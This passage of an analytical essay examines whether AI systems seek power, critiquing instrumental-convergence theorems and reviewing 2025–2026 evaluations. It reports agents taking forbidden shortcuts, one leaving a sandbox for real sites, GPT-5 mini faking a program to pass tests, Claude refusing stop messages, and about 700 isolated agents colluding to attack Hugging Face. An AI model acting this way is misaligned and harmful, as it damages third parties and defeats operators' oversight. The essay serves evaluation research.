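Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two ways to respond. If they accept that agents would go to Dreamland, designers have a simple way to make the agents harmless. If they instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that one armchair is much like another, they can no longer argue from the number of states.

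The second response is more plausible. An agent that wants something in the outside world will usually value all nine chairs the same, so they count as one outcome, and the left door is again best in three cases out of four. Counting states shows what most goals favour only if the states differ in ways that could matter to those goals, and we can't know whether they do without knowing something about the goals. The objection therefore defeats the idea that the theorems work without any such knowledge, but it doesn't give designers an easy fix, because an agent whose goals have nothing to do with the armchairs has no reason to choose them.

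Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. These counts are the same as in the building example, but nobody would conclude that Thorstad has a 75% chance of committing a crime, or even that he was lucky to turn out honest. Thinking of more crimes would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more dangerous.

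He argues that the same is true of an AI system that can learn values and has had reasonable, if imperfect, training. A defender can reply that the theorems describe what to expect *before* we know anything about training. Tarsney argues that if goals tend to favour power by default and it is hard to give a system the goals we want, then nobody should be extremely confident, before using a new system, that its training has removed this tendency.

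The reply justifies some caution, but it depends on the claim that giving AI systems good goals is hard, and no theorem in this group supports that claim. Tarsney himself says it isn't clear whether this will be hard. We need experiments to find out how closely the goals of trained systems resemble random ones.

### Goals come first

All of these results assume that an agent has a goal and a way of choosing, and derive power-seeking from the two together. The goal is necessary because an agent that got the same reward at every exit would have no reason to prefer the left door, and Tarsney has to exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. The theorems therefore support a limited form of the means claim. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, and it faces choices it can't undo, it will often be more likely than not to take the option that leaves it able to do more.

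The theorems don't support the drive claim, and they include counterexamples to it. In a quarter of cases, the best policy in the building is to go right and give up three exits, and the agent that does so is as rational as any other. Gallow proves more generally that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, each is the more rational choice under infinitely many possible desires.

In the second row of Tarsney's table, a random agent takes the more powerful option with probability 1 because that option offers more of what the agent already wants, whatever that is. So even though practically every rational agent shares this tendency, it need not be part of rationality, and the result doesn't establish the drive claim. Tarsney also notes that the guarantee would fail if agents could have preferences about their own actions, because an agent might then dislike seeking power strongly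 enough to refuse it. That agent could still predict and plan as well as the others.

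## What AI systems show, and what to measure

If most goals favour power and training doesn't change this, we should expect AI systems to seek more power as they get better at noticing opportunities to gain it. The theorems can't show whether this happens, but researchers have begun to test real systems, mostly language models that act through software tools. So far, the results depend heavily on the test.

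### Better mathematics, same answer box

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported results for three of the strongest models of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored highest, at 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model of that name and reported a score of 98%.

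OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch scored. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld. Epoch also corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026, so Astra's score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Even so, a rise from 13% to 98% is hard to explain without much better mathematical ability.

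Astra's ability has limits too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required computer-checkable proofs. Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that during the test, a model can run calculations of up to 30 seconds each and submit an answer. If the answer is a whole number of up to ten digits, a weak model and a strong one have the same ten billion options, or about 33 bits of empowerment, but the strong model is better at picking the right one.

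So ability can increase greatly while control over the world stays very small, as it does for the mathematician with the notebook. The scores are also weak evidence about whether Astra tends to seek power, because a mathematics test gives it almost no opportunity to do so.

### Measuring an agent's influence in bits

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much influence language model agents have when they have tools. It estimates "effective" empowerment, which depends on what an agent actually does, rather than ordinary empowerment, which depends on what it could do.

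In one method, researchers collect many runs in which the agent has different goals. They then train a neural network to identify which later situation followed a given moment. If the network does this much better when it is also given the agent's action, that action had a large influence on what happened.

The four-exit example shows how effective empowerment differs from ordinary empowerment. In the hall, an agent that always leaves by B has 1.58 bits of ordinary empowerment, because it could have used any of three exits. Its effective empowerment is 0 bits, because its action never varies. An agent that people send to A, B and C equally often, and that complies, has 1.58 bits of both. An agent that picks one of the three exits at random also has 1.58 bits of both, so the measure can't distinguish it from the compliant agent here. The measure separates purposeful agents from erratic ones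 better over longer tasks, where random choices tend to undo each other.

In two small games where Song and colleagues could calculate the exact values, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. Agents that reasoned in writing before each move had more influence. Without that reasoning, effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits, and the agents earned less reward.

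They also tested GPT-4o, o3 and two other models, all now well behind the best, on copies of real websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher effective empowerment earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on comparing prices than on navigating the site.

In the exceptions, models scored high for reasons other than doing their tasks well. One model did badly at tasks on a copy of Reddit but scored high because it left the copy for real websites in 40% of its runs. In a simulated customer service task for a shop, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made many invalid requests and got many different error messages back. The smaller models did control which error message appeared, but that control wasn't useful.

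Song and colleagues also set up a site where an agent had to find login details before it could start work. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an error in the approximation.)

They suggest that a jump like this could alert people to an agent that is gaining more access than intended. But it would also alert them to an agent that was just doing its job. GPT-4o had to log in to complete its tasks, so the jump shows that it gained power, but not that it sought more than the work required.

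### Training by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system when its attempts succeed. Many people expect this to encourage power-seeking more than training a model to imitate text does. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval to test this idea. It has 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judges whether each answer contains reasoning of that kind.

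Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the test to sixteen versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. In the last stage, the model received rewards when an automatic checker accepted its answers, for example in mathematics or coding.

| Point in training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
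| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

About 13 points of the 21-point rise came before reinforcement learning began. The results up to step 200 alone would suggest that reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to pursue instrumental goals, but comparing only the first and last versions would suggest the opposite. The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

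One possible explanation is that a model gains little from acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown when it is rewarded only for correct answers. That would fit the means claim. But Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just have learned to write down such reasoning less often.

The percentages are unreliable, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers overall and 55% at the peak. The test also covers only what a model writes. In one scenario, an agent reports on a delayed project to a boss who may replace the agent if the project fails. A misleading report could count as instrumental behaviour, although many people would write one without wanting power.

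### When the permitted route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models act as agents in seven office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget task, the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

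The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rate depended mostly on whether the shortcut was necessary or useful:

| Situation | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |

Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference. Even with the official route blocked, in most runs the agent didn't take the shortcut. In one of those runs, GPT-5.5 reported that the budget was still short and left the task unfinished.

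The last two rows resemble moving the reward to exit D to see whether an agent still goes left. An agent seeking extra credits for their own sake would take them even when they didn't help with the task. These agents almost never did, so the behaviour looks like a means to an end. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the records of all 86 runs and found that the shortcut served the assigned task in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first.

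This is good evidence for the means claim in a narrow setting. The tasks were short, and some of the shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for later sessions, are only loosely related to power. An agent might also behave better because it suspects a test. The researchers found 11 runs in which a model clearly mentioned that it might be in a test, but they couldn't count the runs in which a model suspected this without mentioning it.

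### Do stronger models seek more power?

In that study, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in about 17% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Zero in 168 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. When the official route was open, the ten models completed 98.9% of the tasks overall, so differences in skill can't explain much of this gap.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested how seven models managed a Linux computer through 2,800 tasks. It counted actions as power-seeking if they took resources, avoided oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed. An AI judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers rejected 11 of them. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the seven models tested.

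Azarm and colleagues give completion rates for five of the models:

| Model | Tasks completed | Corrected power-seeking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 1.03% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 1.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31–43% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20–38% | 0.28% |

The stronger models in this table have somewhat higher rates. But each model did 400 tasks, so 1% is only about four tasks. Grok 4 Fast may have the lowest rate partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five steps.

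Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of the seven, at 5.56%, but some of its cases look more like mistakes than ambition. An agent that misunderstands what it is allowed to do can take as much control as an ambitious one. After finishing a task, for example, Gemini would start the next one on the list before anyone had given it instructions, guessing from the name what it involved.

Models that needed 16 to 20 steps for a task sought power in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for those that finished in five steps or fewer. This may partly be because longer tasks give an agent more chances to overstep. Threatening the models with termination if they failed too many tests didn't raise the overall rate, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it. If the models had a general instinct for self-preservation, the rate would probably have risen. However, when Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate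 fell below the limit, it went back to repair earlier failures and said it was trying to avoid termination.

Claude Opus 4.6 also refused 60–70% of messages telling it to stop because of a security incident. It thought an attacker had sent them. The researchers counted these refusals separately from power-seeking, which is reasonable if the agent was trying to protect its operators. But the same behavior could keep a real operator from stopping the agent when necessary.

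The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, placed Astra in a simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks there against simulated maintainers of open-source software. Such attacks reach their victims by tampering with software the victims rely on.

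OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to take excessive access in workplace tests. Socket describes another simulation, with 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials.

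These results show that a more capable model can misbehave less overall than its predecessor but engage in one kind of misbehavior more often. They don't show a steady rise or fall in power-seeking as capability increases.

### Why the results disagree

The tests use different kinds of tasks. A model that can finish its task honestly has little reason to overstep, so a test full of hard or impossible tasks will produce more violations than a test of ordinary work. Instructions also matter. In another evaluation, UK AISI found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took two. OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access, and that the institute considers this a possible cause. Breaking an unstated rule is weaker evidence of a bad tendency than breaking a rule the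 agent has read.

A model's tools and skill also affect how many attacks it completes. Suppose two models each attempt an unrequested attack in 30% of runs, and the stronger one succeeds in 90% of its attempts while the weaker one succeeds in 20%. The stronger model will complete attacks in 27% of runs and the weaker one in 6%, although they are equally inclined to attack. To separate ability from inclination, an evaluator has to count attempts as well as successes.

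Training can make a model behave well in situations that resemble a known failure without changing what it does elsewhere. OpenAI designed its test after a security incident in July 2026. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Astra's advantage over Sol is far smaller in realistic work settings, only two to three times. The post argues that OpenAI has trained away particular symptoms without fixing the cause, and that other explanations are unlikely. It may be right about the training, but the tests also differ in their tasks and tools, so the smaller advantage doesn't establish that.

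Evaluators sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. For example, in the evaluation with live internet access, UK AISI ran Sol without its cyber classifiers, which are meant to prevent misuse. Removing safeguards makes a test more informative about what the model itself tends to do, but less informative about what will happen when a customer uses the protected version.

### Pursuing a task or wanting power

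The July incident began when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of large numbers of agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

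Many of these agents had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test. They were in much the same position as the agents in *Instrumental Choices* whose official route was blocked, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but expected it to help them and the others.

The agents sought power, since they acted to reach systems and information that they couldn't reach before. But an agent that wants a better score has a reason to do this even if it doesn't value power. Some agents also agreed to risk failing their own tasks in experiments meant to get information for the group. This is hard to explain as self-preservation, though a group can gain power through members who sacrifice themselves.

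The UK institute similarly explained the behaviour it had observed, saying the agent was persistently pursuing its assigned objective and exploring routes its operators hadn't anticipated, according to IT Brief UK. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, an investigator of the July incident called it a major warning shot. A reader replied that the problem might be simpler, because communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help a system that tries very hard to complete a task.

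That explanation is plausible but hardly reassuring, since Hugging Face was no better off for having attackers that wanted a high score rather than control of the company. It matters mainly for prevention. If agents overstep because a task is impossible, developers can check that tasks can be completed, reward agents for reporting that they are stuck, and restrict their access. If agents wanted power for its own sake, easier tasks wouldn't remove the motive.

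METR's evidence can't completely rule out a desire for power for its own sake. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A better test would offer agents power that didn't help with their task, or that made it harder. If an agent kept taking that power, this would be much stronger evidence of such a desire.

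### What an evaluator should measure

An evaluator who wants to know how intelligent a system is has to choose a definition first, because each one calls for different data.

| If intelligence means | Measure | Watch out for |
|---|---|---|
| Success at goals | Results on many different assigned tasks | Faked successes |
| Having or gaining options | What the agent can reliably bring about, before and after it acts | Useless options |
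| Changing the world as intended | The final state compared with what would have happened without the agent | Side effects and luck |
| Understanding | Answers to new questions, including what would happen if something changed | Memorised answers |

When GPT-5 mini couldn't build a piece of software in the SysAdmin study, it made a fake program that produced the outputs the automatic tests expected. An evaluator who looked only at the test results would have wrongly counted this as success. Making the fake took some understanding of the tests, so an evaluator interested in understanding might still give it partial credit.

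A mathematics score is a reasonable measure for the first and last rows but nearly useless for the other two. The login experiment has the opposite strengths, because it records a gain in options but shows little about how well the agent understood the site. Two careful evaluators can therefore rank the same systems differently.

None of the four measurements establishes whether a system will seek power. To test that, an evaluator has to give the system opportunities to take power and vary whether power is useful, whether the rules forbid taking it, and whether the system can succeed honestly. She should also record what the task required, as Azarm and colleagues tried to do, because otherwise she can't distinguish a login the task required from an attempt to gain control.

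### Two evaluators and a delivery company

Suppose a delivery company replaces its scheduling program with a new version. Ruth and Tomas test both versions many times and agree on every result:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries on time | 80% | 90% |
| Correct answers about why deliveries are late | 75% | 70% |
| Takes another depot's vans without permission when short of vans | 2% | 12% |
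| Takes another depot's vans when it has enough | 0% | 0% |

Ruth and Tomas could accept each other's data and still disagree about whether the new version is more intelligent. Ruth thinks intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so she calls the new version more intelligent. Tomas thinks intelligence is understanding, so he calls the new version slightly less intelligent.

The manager wants to know how often the new version will take vans without permission over the next hundred working days. She expects the depot to be short of vans on 25 of them, under much the same conditions as in the tests. Ruth multiplies 25 by 12% and gets three days. Tomas doesn't call the program intelligent, but he has to get the same answer, because the calculation uses only the rate at which the program takes vans and the number of days when the depot will be short.

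Ruth might forecast more than three days because she thinks more intelligent systems seek more power. That is an additional claim about how such systems behave, and her definition doesn't support it. If she had evidence for it, Tomas would have to consider that evidence too, after replacing "more intelligent" with "better at delivering on time".

If the manager then lets the program hire drivers, the van tests may no longer predict its behaviour well. Ruth and Tomas might disagree about what it will do because they disagree about how far its behaviour with vans carries over to people and money. They could test that in a simulation by leaving the program short of drivers and seeing whether it hires more than its budget allows.
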